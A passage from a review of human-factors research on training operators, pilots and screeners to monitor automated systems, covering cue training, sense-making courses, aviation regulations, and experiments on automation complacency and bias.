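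These studies compare people who already differ in cue utilisation, so they cannot show that teaching cues would make the lower group resemble the higher one. Part of the difference may be a general aptitude for picking up cues. In experiments that Wiggins and colleagues published in 2014, people with greater cue utilisation landed a simulated aircraft more accurately after four attempts and learned to operate a drone in fewer trials. An employer could use the test to select monitors, or to identify which ones need more practice, without knowing whether training improves the ability.

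The most direct evidence that teaching people which cues to look for helps comes from pilots who fly by sight and must turn back before cloud closes in. Worsening weather often begins with small changes in the cloud base, visibility or the colour of the terrain, and pilots who notice them late can fly into conditions they are not trained to handle. Wiggins and O'Hare built a computer course called WeatherWise to teach these cues, and in 2003 they reported a test with 66 pilots. Trained pilots said they were more likely to use the cues, and there was some evidence that they made better-timed decisions in a simulated flight. However, these pilots were looking out of a window for a known danger, and we don't yet know whether a similar course would help a control-room operator notice an automation fault.

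### What a bomb looks like on an X-ray

Airport screeners know where to look, but they have difficulty recognizing familiar objects, which look strange in an X-ray image. A knife seen edge-on may appear as only a thin line, and the parts of a homemade bomb can resemble ordinary electronics. Other objects in the bag may also overlap the dangerous one.

In 2004 McCarley, Kramer and colleagues had volunteers search for knives in X-ray images of cluttered bags. Over five sessions, the volunteers became faster and more sensitive. Eye-tracking showed that the whole gain in sensitivity came from recognising the knife once they looked at it, and that they had not become any better at getting their eyes to it. When the researchers introduced unfamiliar knives, performance dropped.

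RAPT taught new drivers to look at a place they would have ignored, whereas the volunteers learned to interpret what they were already looking at. The SEEV model covers only the first kind of learning, since it predicts where the eyes go. A course for people who monitor automation may need to teach both. A pilot must look at the mode label at the right time and also realise when the word on it is wrong for that stage of flight.

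The drop with unfamiliar knives suggests that screeners should practise with many kinds of threat, seen from many angles. X-Ray Tutor, a training program from Adrian Schwaninger's group in Zurich, provides this practice and adapts the difficulty to each screener. In 2008 Koller, Schwaninger and colleagues reported that working screeners who used it regularly became better at detecting forbidden objects, including ones that only resembled those in the training. Airports can also project images of fictional threats into scans of real bags so that screeners can practise on the job, although neither method can include a type of weapon that nobody has thought of.

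### How nuclear operators make cues stand out

Some operators don't wait for a designer or a trainer to help them. In *Finishing the Interface Design*, Roth describes a field study she did with Mumaw, Vicente and Burns at two Canadian nuclear power plants. One had an older control room with almost entirely analogue instruments, and the other had somewhat more computer technology. The researchers observed and interviewed operators during normal running, when the plant is supposed to be quiet and monitoring to resemble a vigilance task.

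They concluded that the work was closer to solving problems. The operators decided what needed watching and changed the control room to suit. They removed or reduced meaningless changes, obtained information that the designers had not intended to provide, and made important indications easier to notice. For example, an operator concerned about a slowly filling tank might set an alarm to sound well below the dangerous level. Roth and her colleagues call these adjustments "finishing the design".

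In the earlier SEEV example, such a change could do as much as training. If the pilot marked the mode label so that its salience rose from 1 to 3, its score would rise from 3 to 5. The mark would keep working when the pilot was tired or busy, whereas an expectation might not. But somebody has to know what to mark, which takes the same understanding of the system as forming a good expectation.

Newer control rooms may make this harder. Vicente, Roth and Mumaw (2001), in *How do operators monitor a complex, dynamic work domain?*, followed the first study with one in a more computerised plant. *More About Operator Monitoring under Normal Operations* reports that this second study covered 11 operators and about 88 hours of observation. The operators kept their workload manageable, but the computer-based room required them to know more about the interface itself. An operator may have to know which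 page of a computer display contains a reading before looking at it, whereas a wall of dials keeps every reading somewhere in view. In SEEV terms, each look at the computer display then takes more effort.

These studies describe what experienced operators do, but did not measure whether those who adapted their control room more also caught more faults. They do suggest that a course could teach trainees to arrange reminders for whatever has become important that day, in addition to teaching them a list of cues.

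### What a trained expectation can hide

Teaching people to expect certain cues could make them miss the rest, because attention to one place leaves less for others. Psychologists call the extreme case inattentional blindness, a failure to notice something plainly visible because attention is on something else. In a 1999 experiment by Simons and Chabris, people counted the passes between basketball players in a film, and about half failed to notice a person in a gorilla suit walking through the game.

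Experts can also miss things they aren't looking for. In 2013 Drew, Võ and Wolfe asked 24 radiologists, who had trained for years to find white spots, to look for small lumps in lung scans. The last scan contained a picture of a dark gorilla many times larger than a typical lump. Twenty of the radiologists did not report seeing it, although eye-tracking showed that most of those 20 had looked directly at it.

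The radiologists who missed the gorilla probably did so because they had been told to look for one thing, rather than because of their medical training. When the researchers gave the same task to people without that training, none of them noticed the gorilla, probably for the same reason. The radiologists did slightly better, perhaps because finding lumps took less of their attention. Similarly, the volunteers who searched for knives did worse with unfamiliar knives than with familiar ones, but this doesn't show that they did worse than people with no practice. There is therefore better evidence that trained expectations fail to help people notice new cues than that they make people worse at noticing them.

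An expectation could still plausibly do harm when it is wrong for the situation, as it was when idle thrust looked right to the crew of flight 1951. Similarly, a pilot whose course covered only one kind of altimeter failure might be quick to mistake a different failure for that one. To find out, researchers would have to test trained and untrained people on faults the course left out, because average scores on the faults it included cannot reveal this harm.

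Training can reduce this risk by teaching why a cue matters. A driver who has learned that anything large can hide a pedestrian is better prepared for a new street than one who has memorised nine photographs, and RAPT's results in unfamiliar situations suggest that trainees can learn in this way. Control room operators can similarly learn how readings should relate to one another. For example, an operator who knows that a tank's level should rise when more water enters than leaves can notice that something is wrong when it doesn't, even without having met the fault before.

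A display can also make such relationships visible. Ecological displays show the physical constraints on a process, such as the balance between flows in and out, while the more common mimic displays diagram the pipes and pumps. In *Providing Operator Support During Monitoring for Unanticipated Events Through Ecological Interface Design*, Lau, Jamieson and colleagues compared the two types of display by testing licensed nuclear operators in a full-scale simulator. The ecological displays markedly improved operators' monitoring for events that nobody had anticipated, but made no difference in other types of task.

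## Training airline pilots to monitor the flight path

A pilot can look straight at an important indication without realising what it means. Mumaw and Billman, in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*, describe an experiment in which Sarter and colleagues put a simulated Boeing 747 into the wrong autopilot mode. In that mode, the aircraft would stay level at the point where it should begin its descent. Only four of the 20 pilots made sure the autopilot was in the right mode in time. Nine of the other 16 had looked at the label naming the wrong mode but did not act on it. Many of the pilots whose aircraft failed to descend were surprised and did not understand why it had stayed level.

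Teaching those nine pilots to look at the label more often probably wouldn't have helped much, because they had already looked. In their NASA review, Mumaw and colleagues argue that monitoring is a way of making sense of a situation, not a pattern of eye movements, and that courses should teach it that way. They searched for training studies in aviation, medicine, air traffic control, driving and sport, but only a few of the studies with pilots were strong.

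### Expectation, check and surprise

Pilots have general knowledge about flying, such as how quickly the aircraft slows down in a descent and what the autopilot does in each mode. Mumaw and colleagues call this a mental model. A pilot combines it with current readings and past experience, perhaps of landing at the same airport last week, to build a situation model of the current flight. For example, a pilot whose mental model includes the fact that a tailwind carries an aircraft further while it descends can add to the situation model that today's tailwind will leave the aircraft too high at the next waypoint, a fixed point on the route.

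Monitoring then runs in a cycle:

1. The pilot expects a certain reading, such as thrust rising after the flaps extend.
2. The pilot checks the relevant indication and compares it with the expected value.
3. If the two agree, the pilot updates the situation model and moves on to the next question. If they differ, the pilot is surprised and looks for the reason in related indications.
4. The pilot revises the situation model and decides whether to act. Any action creates a new expectation to check.

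On flight 1951, a pilot following this cycle might have been surprised that the thrust levers weren't moving, then seen the word RETARD on the main display and concluded that nothing was holding the speed. The pilot would also have needed to know where to look.

Readings also vary when nothing is wrong. Airspeed fluctuates slightly throughout an approach, so the pilot has to judge whether a drop is normal or the start of something worse. Expectations can also cause pilots to miss an error. Mumaw and colleagues cite the 2008 crash of Spanair flight 5022 on take-off as a case in which people looked at a setting and saw what they expected to see. The crew had gone through the checklist without noticing that the flaps were in the wrong position, and the warning that should have alerted them had failed.

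Their account of monitoring draws on pilot interviews, accident reports and general psychology. At the time, they knew of no study that had tried to teach people to build a situation model. The closest evidence comes from an experiment by Doane and colleagues in which pilots predicted how an aircraft would behave. Less experienced pilots did as well as experienced ones when general knowledge was enough, but worse when they had to combine it with details of the situation. If combining the two is the difficult part, pilots will need practice in applying their knowledge to particular flights as well as lectures on how the aircraft works.

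### Teaching a scan or teaching how the aircraft responds

In some studies, experienced pilots glance at each instrument more briefly than less experienced pilots do, and they are more likely to check readings that matter less at that moment, such as the heading during a change of altitude. Bellenkes used such findings in the 1999 project whose trainees stopped following an expert's scan once the cues were gone.

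Bellenkes noticed that the less experienced pilots did not seem to understand the delayed effects of their control movements. For example, raising the nose makes an aircraft climb, and the climb gradually reduces its speed unless the pilot adds thrust. He therefore taught relationships like this one to people who had never flown. They did much better than the considerably more experienced pilots in his two earlier experiments.

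This is weak evidence because the experiments may have differed in more than the teaching. But the novices' inexperience should have made them perform worse, so the result is hard to dismiss entirely. It also fits the cycle, because a person who knows that a climb affects speed has a reason to check the speed and does not need to memorise a sequence of glances.

Froger and colleagues taught a more general habit, limiting each glance to two seconds. Some trainees kept to the limit better a day later, but training did not improve performance on the tasks. The tasks were also far simpler than flying an airliner, where a pilot may sometimes need more than two seconds to understand a display.

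Mumaw and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop searching for an ideal scan. Nobody has identified one that covers all the displays on a modern flight deck, and the relevant display changes with the phase of flight. The direct evidence that a scan cannot be taught is thin, mainly one failed attempt with older instruments. Still, the RAPT experiments with new drivers support Mumaw and colleagues' conclusion, since those drivers looked in better places after learning what a parked lorry might hide.

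### Training whole crews

The most informative experiment in the review is ESSAI (Enhanced Safety through Situation Awareness Integration), which the European Union funded. "Situation awareness" is the usual term in aviation for knowing what is happening and what is likely to happen next. The researchers grouped 32 British, Italian and German airline pilots into 16 crews of two. Eight crews took the new course, and the other eight had the kind of simulator session airlines already used.

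The ESSAI crews watched a DVD that explained the main ideas with filmed examples. They then played a simple game in which they had to apply those ideas to find their way to a goal in the training room. Finally, they flew two simulated flights with problems that called for good judgement more than difficult flying, and reviewed each flight on video with an instructor.

All 16 crews also flew a test flight before and after training. Assessors scored each crew at about 20 key moments, on a three-point scale, for whether the pilots noticed what was happening, understood it and thought ahead. The two groups had similar scores before training, but only the ESSAI crews improved.

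This study is stronger than most on pilot monitoring because it had both a control group and a test before training. However, each group had only eight crews, and the final test came soon after the course. The course also combined so many elements that nobody can tell whether the DVD and the game added anything to the simulator practice.

The other large programme, Advanced Crew Resource Management (ACRM), shows how much training can depend on procedures. Crew resource management is the standard airline training in teamwork and communication. Holt, Boehm-Davis and Hansberger added four steps for crews: brief, discuss, advocate and resolve. Among other things, pilots agreed in advance what to monitor and say aloud. At the regional airline where the trained fleet did better after a year, the designers had written these steps into the crews' ordinary procedures. This was slow, and the study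 took four years.

A second study, at a major airline, compared three versions of the training within a three-day refresher course. One group had the usual training, another learned the four actions as part of revised procedures, and a third learned the actions separately and kept its existing procedures. The group with revised procedures did somewhat better than the group with the usual training, and the group that learned the actions separately did worst. Actions learned separately may have been one more thing to remember in an already busy cockpit, whereas the revised procedures specified when to use them. Whatever the reason, the benefit at the regional airline is poor evidence that a course would help if it left procedures unchanged.

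Robinson had better results in 2000 with a one-day classroom course. It taught pilots to look ahead, brief each other when they weren't busy, and use the time this saved to catch errors. Eight trained crews and 35 untrained crews then flew a simulated flight with three planned events. Trained crews scored 96% for anticipating what would happen next, compared with 76% for untrained crews, and they also handled errors better. British Airways later included the main material in its own training.

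Robinson's result suggests that a course can help without expensive simulator time. But the comparison has no scores from before the course, so the eight trained crews may already have been better. Mumaw and colleagues also note that the published details are limited.

### Which shorter courses helped

Potter's training in altitude calls was a web course of about half an hour. It led helicopter pilots to make more calls but not detectably fewer errors. Saying "200 feet to go" is an easy habit to teach and count, but it helps only if somebody then levels the aircraft in time.

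Kearns tested a broader course in 2011 with 36 private pilots, who had flown an average of 165 hours. Twelve had 90 minutes of instruction and exercises, including several flights in a simple simulator with a control yoke and pedals. Another 12 had the same instruction, but watched videos of those flights and imagined they were flying. The remaining 12 had no training. Everyone then flew a realistic simulator and answered questions about the current situation.

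Both trained groups answered the questions much better than the untrained group, by about 1.5 standard deviations for the pilots who had imagined flying and slightly less for those who had used the simulator. Neither kind of training helped with managing workload, which Kearns measured by having pilots watch for memorised letters while they flew.

With only 12 pilots in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference between imagining and flying. It does suggest that people can learn to follow a situation without handling the controls, which is encouraging for those who supervise automation. But the untrained group had no alternative course, so some of the trained pilots' advantage may have come from greater motivation or from knowing what interested the experimenters.

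A more elaborate programme had less success. Bolstad, Endsley and colleagues tried to improve private pilots' situation awareness by training skills such as using checklists, understanding instructions from air traffic control, switching between tasks and planning for problems. In three experiments, they compared trained pilots with control groups on a total of 45 questions about the situation during simulated flights. The trained pilots improved significantly more on five questions and the control groups on two. About two significant differences would be likely by chance alone. Flying performance did not improve, and on one measure the control group did better.

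The pilots may have needed more practice in the component skills, or those skills may not have been what limited their awareness. In ESSAI, by contrast, crews practised noticing, understanding and thinking ahead during whole flights.

### A cycle for practising a late descent

Mumaw and colleagues recommend training in repeated cycles of concepts, briefing, simulation and debriefing, a structure Knecht and colleagues set out in 2016. Their example is an aircraft that is too high on its descent. This often happens because air traffic control keeps it at cruising altitude past the flight computer's planned descent point.

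The trainee first learns why a late descent clearance makes an altitude and speed restriction hard to meet. A common rule of thumb allows three nautical miles for every 1,000 feet of descent. Suppose an aircraft at 32,000 feet has to cross a waypoint at or below 17,000 feet and at no more than 260 knots. It has to lose 15,000 feet, which takes about 45 miles. If the controller clears it to descend with only 36 miles to go, a normal descent would lose 12,000 feet and leave the aircraft 3,000 feet too high. The pilot could descend more steeply, but that makes it harder to slow down. The trainee also learns how the autopilot behaves when the aircraft is above its planned path, and which display shows the distance from that path.

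In the briefing before the simulated flight, the instructor tells the pilots what to concentrate on. In early sessions, this may include which indications to watch. In later sessions, the instructor lets the pilots work that out themselves, or doesn't warn them about a surprise to come.

In the simulation, the controller delays the crew's descent. The pilots must notice the threat, estimate whether they can still meet the restriction, and either adjust their descent or tell the controller they cannot comply.

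In the debriefing, the pilots review when they first suspected a problem, what they checked, and what value they expected. If they looked only at the outcome, they would count the exercise as a success even if they had met the restriction just because the tailwind dropped.

The feedback is therefore quite different from a voice that announces "hit" or "miss", and it comes later. Mumaw and colleagues expect immediate feedback to produce faster improvement during training and delayed feedback to help pilots apply what they learned to new situations, but they acknowledge that researchers have not established how this trade-off works for pilots. An instructor may not always be necessary, since in one comparison people who debriefed themselves benefited about as much as those debriefed by an expert.

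Several short cycles are probably better than one long session. A pilot who practises being held too high by a controller, and then being too high because of a shortened route, may notice what the two situations have in common.

The review also suggests teaching pilots to share their expectations aloud. Airlines told Mumaw and colleagues that they still struggle to get pilots to point out deviations promptly. In the late descent, the pilot flying could state the next altitude and speed restriction, mention the unexpected tailwind, and ask the pilot monitoring to watch the distance above the planned path. The pilot flying could also say that the autopilot should be back on that path by 15 miles before the waypoint, and ask for a warning if it isn't. The pilot monitoring would then know what to watch and when to speak, and could object if the plan seemed wrong.

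When the review appeared, nobody had compared this whole cycle with another use of the same training time. ESSAI, which combined concepts, simulated flights and debriefings, came closest.

### Tests of sense-making courses

NASA researchers then tested a course built around the idea. For *The Effects of Training and Flight Director Use on Pilot Monitoring Performance* (2021), Billman, Mumaw and colleagues recruited 19 first officers from a major American airline. Each served as pilot monitoring in a Boeing 737 simulator, alongside a captain who was secretly working with the researchers. The captain made planned mistakes for the first officer to notice, such as choosing the wrong autopilot mode or asking for flaps at too high a speed.

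The pilots flew two descents, had an hour of training and then flew two more. During the training, they learned the cycle of questions, evidence and action, drew it from memory and applied it to the flights they had just made. They also watched a video of another pilot and described how that pilot could have monitored better. The four descents contained 15 challenges, and the researchers scored most of the pilots' responses from 1 (clearly unacceptable) to 4 (ideal).

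| Pilots | Average score before training | Average score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Flew descents 1 and 2 first, then 3 and 4 | 2.51 | 3.19 |
| Flew descents 3 and 4 first, then 1 and 2 | 3.17 | 3.28 |
| All 19 | 2.80 | 3.23 |

Thirteen pilots improved, one stayed the same and five got worse. The overall gain was statistically significant, but pilots did not resolve problems any faster. Most of the gain came from the group that started with descents 1 and 2. On descents 3 and 4, pilots who had taken the course scored almost the same as those who had not (3.19 against 3.17). The difference between the two groups' gains could be due to chance, but it is unclear whether the course helps with every kind of challenge.

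The larger problem is that the experiment had no control group. The pilots may have improved because the first two descents gave them practice, or because those descents made them wary of the captain, with whom they flew again about an hour later. Billman and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities. The pilots who did worst at first improved most, which usually happens when some of the low scores are due to bad luck.

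Eye-tracking gave some support to the sense-making account. On four challenges that depended heavily on a particular display, successful pilots seemed to adapt where they looked to the problem more than unsuccessful pilots did. The numbers were too small for a firm conclusion, and the course had not taught pilots where to look.

The researchers later moved the training online, where airlines could use it more easily. In *Initial Measures Show Web-Delivered Learning Module Improves Pilots' Monitoring & Anticipation* (Billman, Corry and colleagues, 2025), 38 American airline pilots worked through an interactive tutorial on managing a descent. They took a multiple-choice test before the tutorial and a different version two days after it. The average score rose from 53.9% to 80.0%, or from about 8 to 12 correct answers out of 15, and all but one pilot improved.

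This is a large gain, but it is in learning within the course, the second of Kirkpatrick's levels. Scores rose most, by 33.7 percentage points, on questions about the tutorial's core concepts. Some of these questions asked pilots to match a newly taught term with an example. Scores on questions about managing height and speed rose by 21.2 points. Pilots also wrote a briefing for a descent, and in an early analysis they more often mentioned a developing threat at the airport. The study again had no control group, and Billman and colleagues have yet to test whether the tutorial improves performance in a simulator.

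*The Sensemaking Model for Airline Pilot Training* describes another online course, which taught the same NASA framework to 20 people and used survey questions to evaluate the design. Survey answers can show whether pilots found the course worthwhile, but not whether they monitor better.

### Planning for lapses in attention

Mumaw and colleagues write that "training should not be dedicated to vigilance or sustained effort," although some pilots and trainers told them that crews already know how to monitor and just need to try harder. An American industry team had analysed 18 accidents and incidents in which pilots lost track of the aircraft's speed or attitude, and something had distracted the crew in every one. In an earlier accident, in 1972, all three crew members of Eastern Airlines flight 401 were trying to solve a suspected landing-gear problem. One of them accidentally knocked the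 autopilot out of its altitude-holding mode, and nobody noticed the aircraft descending for several minutes before it crashed.

More effort might not have saved that crew, since its members were already working hard on the wrong problem. Mumaw and colleagues would instead teach pilots to predict when the flight path will need most attention and to finish other work before then. Pilots can also tie checks to events that are sure to happen, such as a new instruction from air traffic control, so they do not have to remember to look. Some pilots have personal rules for interruptions, such as turning back to other tasks after three failed attempts to enter something in the flight computer.

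Pilots may find it easier to stay attentive for short periods than for long ones. Casner and Schooler suggested that pilots can partly suppress mind-wandering when they expect a brief, important period of monitoring. A course could help pilots recognise such periods, even if it cannot help them stay attentive for longer.

The review's advice against vigilance training goes somewhat beyond its evidence. Mumaw and colleagues did not review security monitoring, process control or laboratory research on learning, so they did not weigh the experiments in which feedback improved detection. They found a few attempts to train people to regulate their attention or manage workload, and none succeeded. They have good evidence against simply urging pilots to be vigilant, but weaker evidence for ruling out every form of attention training. Mohrmann later reported tentative signs of a benefit in a case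 study of mindfulness training for pilots.

### What regulators require

American airlines must train pilots to monitor, even though there is uncertainty about how to do it. A Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rule, *Qualification, Service, and Use of Crewmembers and Aircraft Dispatchers* (2013), requires them to include monitoring in flight training with realistic scenarios. Another FAA regulation, *Pilot monitoring* (2024), requires a pilot who is at the controls but not flying to carry out the monitoring duties in the airline's manual. Industry advisers had pressed for better guidance. The ACT ARC, a committee that advises the FAA on airline training, attributed monitoring failures in a series of accidents and incidents partly to inadequate procedures and poor training.

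The most detailed current guidance is the FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022), which is advisory. It recommends teaching pilots what interferes with monitoring, how to recognise when a colleague has stopped monitoring, and how to intervene. A pilot who sees a deviation should first point it out, then suggest a correction, and finally take control if necessary. In one example, the pilot monitoring takes control after getting no response to two challenges. The guidance also recommends "reasonableness checks", in which pilots compare the automation's inputs and outputs with their own rough estimates. Pilots can use the three-miles-per-thousand-feet rule for this.

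Much of this agrees with the NASA review, but the FAA also says that pilots should learn to "maintain vigilance of the flightpath" and to switch between tasks without neglecting it. Mumaw and colleagues consider attention switching a poor target for training. The disagreement is partly about wording, because the FAA also asks for specific strategies, such as identifying vulnerable phases of flight and planning the workload around them. An airline would be following the review's recommendations if it taught these strategies rather than simply reminding its pilots to be vigilant.

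European rules address monitoring through evidence-based training, in which airlines build refresher courses around the skills pilots need and the problems that safety data reveal. According to an EU regulation (2020), the aim is that crews can "identify and manage unexpected situations", with more time for learning and less for formal checks. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, cites substantial rates of undetected error as a reason for in-seat instruction. The instructor takes one of the pilots' seats and may make a deliberate mistake for the trainee to catch, much as the captain did in the NASA experiment.

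### Procedures and displays alongside training

Mumaw and colleagues see three ways to improve monitoring (training, procedures and display design) and recommend developing them together. Procedures can prompt a check at the right moment, as the revised procedures did in the ACRM studies. Some airlines use a routine called "verbalize, verify, monitor", in which pilots say what they intend to do, confirm they have set it correctly, and watch the result.

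Displays can reduce what pilots must remember or work out. A designer can make a reading more prominent when it becomes relevant, show it next to its safe limits, or add a sound when it changes. In many of the accidents in which crews lost control, the aircraft gave no alert for a basic danger such as low airspeed, or gave one that did not attract attention, typically because it made no sound. Even a well-trained pilot might miss such a danger while dealing with something else.

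*Training sensemaking for the modern flight deck* (Mohrmann and Field, 2026) reports an experiment from a 2015 European project in which 14 airline crews faced an ambiguous problem in an Airbus simulator and had to divert in poor weather. Seven crews learned a strategy for making sense of confusing situations and received a reference card. Four others learned the strategy and also had a new display that presented information about risks. The remaining three had neither the training nor the display.

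Training alone did not produce the intended behaviour, and in some respects crews did the opposite. Crews that had the display as well as the training did more to prepare for things that might go wrong. Across all 14 crews, those that spent more time managing uncertainties and alternatives tended to perform better, but this link was not statistically reliable after Mohrmann and Field corrected for the number of comparisons. With only three untrained crews and four with the display, the experiment was too small to establish how much either remedy helps. It also cannot show whether the display would work as well without the training, because no crew had the display alone.

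## Practising with automation that fails

The courses for pilots teach how to check the automation. But people who have watched a system work correctly for months may see little reason to keep checking it. Trainers can give them a reason by making the automation fail during practice.

This training addresses two related problems. Automation complacency means checking an automated system less often than its actual reliability warrants. Automation bias means following wrong advice from an automated aid, or failing to act because the aid gave no prompt.

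### Steady and changing reliability

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people miss failures. The 40 participants spent four 30-minute sessions on a simple flight simulation, steering and managing the fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored the gauges.

*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), an earlier report on 24 adults, describes the procedure in more detail. Each of four gauges had a pointer that normally wavered around the middle of its scale. Sixteen times every ten minutes, a malfunction made a pointer waver around a different point. Usually the automation detected the malfunction, turned on a red light and corrected the fault within four seconds. When the automation missed it, a green "OK" light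 stayed on, and the only sign of trouble was the inconspicuous shift of the pointer underneath. The participant had ten seconds to notice the shift and press a key.

For half of the "constant" group, the automation detected 14 of the 16 malfunctions in every ten-minute block (87.5%), and for the other half it detected nine (56.25%). For the "variable" group, it alternated between these two levels.

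The groups detected similar shares of the remaining malfunctions in the first ten minutes, but the variable group did significantly better in every later block. Its detection rate exceeded 80% after the fourth block, while the constant group's rate stayed low. When the experimenters switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes, the constant group improved but did not catch up.

The amount of practice with failures does not explain this result. Before the shutdown, participants with constantly poor automation encountered 70 failures, seven in each of ten blocks, while those with variable automation encountered 45. Within the constant group, the share of failures detected did not differ significantly between people with the less reliable automation and those with the more reliable version.

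Parasuraman and colleagues suggest that people form an opinion of a device early and stop revising it if the device keeps behaving the same way. Changing reliability would keep them revising it. The detection scores fit this explanation, but they don't measure what people believed.

### Complacency as a way of dividing attention

When people only had to watch the gauges, they detected failures very efficiently, whether the automation's reliability was constant or variable. They could therefore see the shifted pointers well enough. The difference between constant and variable reliability arose when steering and fuel management also needed their attention.

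A failure lasted ten seconds, so a participant had to look at the gauges at least once every ten seconds, or 60 times in a ten-minute block, to be sure of catching it. With the more reliable automation, only two of those 60 looks would reveal a failure, while the steering always needed attention. In terms of the SEEV model, the gauges had low expectancy, which may be why participants looked elsewhere. The experimenters had also told participants to focus on steering and fuel, though they warned them that the automation was imperfect and needed their supervision.

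Paying less attention to the gauges is complacency only when the person looks less often than the likelihood and seriousness of a failure justify. People in this experiment did not seem to weigh those factors closely. Two of the 60 looks would have been useful with the more reliable automation and seven with the less reliable automation, yet people were no better at detecting failures with the less reliable one.

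*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, supports the explanation based on attention. It concludes that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with monitoring, and that it affects experts as well as novices. Incident reports also support this explanation. In *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (2019), Gawron describes Jones and Endsley's analysis of 143 aviation incidents from 1986 to 1992 in which someone had lost track of the situation. The main problem was failure to monitor, most often because another task had distracted the person.

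Differences between people may matter too. Gawron also describes an experiment in which Prinzel and colleagues gave 40 students a questionnaire about their readiness to rely on automation. Students with high scores were worse at both noticing automation failures and steering. If they had only moved attention from the gauges to the steering, they should have steered better. The questionnaire may partly have identified people who find it hard to concentrate on anything dull, since its scores correlated at about 0.6 with proneness to boredom and 0.7 with everyday lapses.

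### Why the first failure is hardest to catch

A first failure is the first malfunction an operator meets after a long run of correct automation. Dietrich Manzey's group in Berlin studied such failures with a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft. The system runs by itself, but if a valve leaks or a sensor breaks, an automated aid raises an alarm, diagnoses the fault and suggests a remedy. The operator can check the diagnosis by clicking on tanks, flow meters and graphs, each of which shows its reading for ten seconds. The clicks show researchers what each person checked.

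Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, tested 24 engineering students and excluded one who did not follow the instructions. The diagnostic aid handled nine faults correctly, then gave no alarm for the tenth. Among students who had never seen the aid fail, 80% did not notice the fault before the system reached an extremely critical state. When the aid missed another fault soon afterwards, only 22% of this group overlooked it. The experimenters had told these students from the start that the aid might fail and that they should cross-check it, but experiencing one failure helped them much more than the warning did.

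Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey propose an explanation in *Misuse of automation*. Each correct diagnosis increases trust, which makes checking seem less necessary. Skipping a check does no harm while the aid is right, so the habit of skipping grows stronger. A failure has a much larger effect in the opposite direction, but until the first one happens, the operator's experience with the aid only encourages them to stop checking.

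The explanation implies that a longer run of correct advice should make the first failure harder to catch. Their experiment, described more fully in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), did not show this. Six of 22 students followed the first wrong diagnosis when it came after five correct ones, compared with only three of 22 when it came after 20. The difference could easily be chance, but it is the opposite of what the explanation implies. Whether a failure is the first may matter more than how many correct diagnoses came before it. Still, seeing 20 correct diagnoses in two hours is very different from working with a reliable system for years.

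Expectation also makes it difficult to compare kinds of failure. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* points out that earlier comparisons of wrong advice and missing advice did not keep people's expectation of an error the same. Someone who has just met one failure is already watching for another, so a fair comparison is between people whose first failure is wrong advice and people whose first failure is missing advice.

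### Practising with wrong diagnoses

In an experiment published in 2008, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey trained 24 people to use a diagnostic aid, to test whether it helps to experience the aid's first failure during training. Some received a few wrong diagnoses during training, while the others only heard that the aid could make mistakes. The researchers measured checking by how much of the information relevant to a diagnosis each person looked at before accepting it.

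People who had encountered wrong diagnoses checked later ones more thoroughly, but the training did not eliminate errors. Manzey and colleagues report that 21% of the participants, about five of the 24, followed a wrong diagnosis in the test. These people had generally checked less than the others throughout.

The benefit also seems to have been narrow. In an exploratory analysis from 2006, the same three researchers found that trainees who had experienced wrong diagnoses did not look at the system more often while the aid reported no fault. They had learned to doubt the aid's diagnoses, but not to consider that it might have missed a fault.

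### Practising with missed alarms

The experiment by Bahner and colleagues tested the reverse case. During training, half of the students faced ten faults, and the aid gave no alarm for two of these. The students had to write down every fault they noticed, and the experimenter told them how well they had done after each 20-minute unit. For the other half, the aid detected all ten faults. In both groups, the aid's diagnosis was correct whenever it raised an alarm.

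The test lasted 100 minutes and contained 14 faults. The aid missed the 10th and the 13th and gave a wrong diagnosis for the 14th.

| Measure in the test | Met missed alarms in training | Only told that the aid could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Checks per minute shortly before a fault | 19.1 | 14.4 |
| Overlooked the first fault without an alarm | 18% | 80% |
| Overlooked the second fault without an alarm | 18% | 22% |
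| Relevant readings checked before accepting a diagnosis | About 60% | About 60% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

The percentages for the first missed alarm correspond to only about two of 11 people and eight of ten, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance. Training with missed alarms made people watch the system more closely when it appeared healthy, and they caught a fault that most untrained people overlooked. The training did not improve how they checked diagnoses.

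Trainees apparently treated the alarm and the diagnosis as separate devices, even though the same aid provided both. Bahner and colleagues see this as desirable in one respect, because a fault in one function should not destroy trust in another that works well. This separation also means that a training course has to include failures of every function people rely on.

Practising with only one kind of failure may even do harm. In a later experiment, 45 people trained for three and a half hours on a simulated process, each with an aid that was reliable, gave wrong diagnoses, or missed faults. A week later, everyone encountered both kinds of failure in a three-hour test. Those who had trained with missed faults showed very high automation bias when the aid gave a wrong diagnosis. Perhaps people who have only seen an aid miss faults find its diagnoses especially believable.

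The same process could help explain why more people followed the wrong diagnosis in Bahner and Manzey's experiment with Elepfandt (74%) than in their experiment with Hüper (21%). Training with wrong diagnoses cannot account for the whole gap. Even if all five people who followed the wrong diagnosis in the experiment with Hüper came from the half that had not had this training, they would make up only about 42% of that half. In the experiment with Elepfandt, however, everyone had met two missed alarms during the test, shortly before the wrong diagnosis. Other differences between the experiments could also be responsible, and neither was designed to test this explanation.

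### One early failure

Manzey and colleagues then tested how long the effect of a single failure lasts, with 88 engineering students in four groups of 22. The students first learned to diagnose faults without help and had to pass a test. They then worked with an aid that carried out the whole repair once they confirmed its diagnosis. The researchers told them all that the aid was highly but not perfectly reliable and that they should always check it.

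For two groups, the aid's first diagnosis of the session was wrong. The aid then gave either five or 20 correct diagnoses before a final wrong one. The other two groups had the same numbers of correct diagnoses without the early failure.

| Correct diagnoses before the final wrong one | Followed it after an early failure | Followed it without an early failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 of 22 | 6 of 22 |
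| 20 | 2 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| Both combined | 2 of 44 (4.5%) | 9 of 44 (20.4%) |

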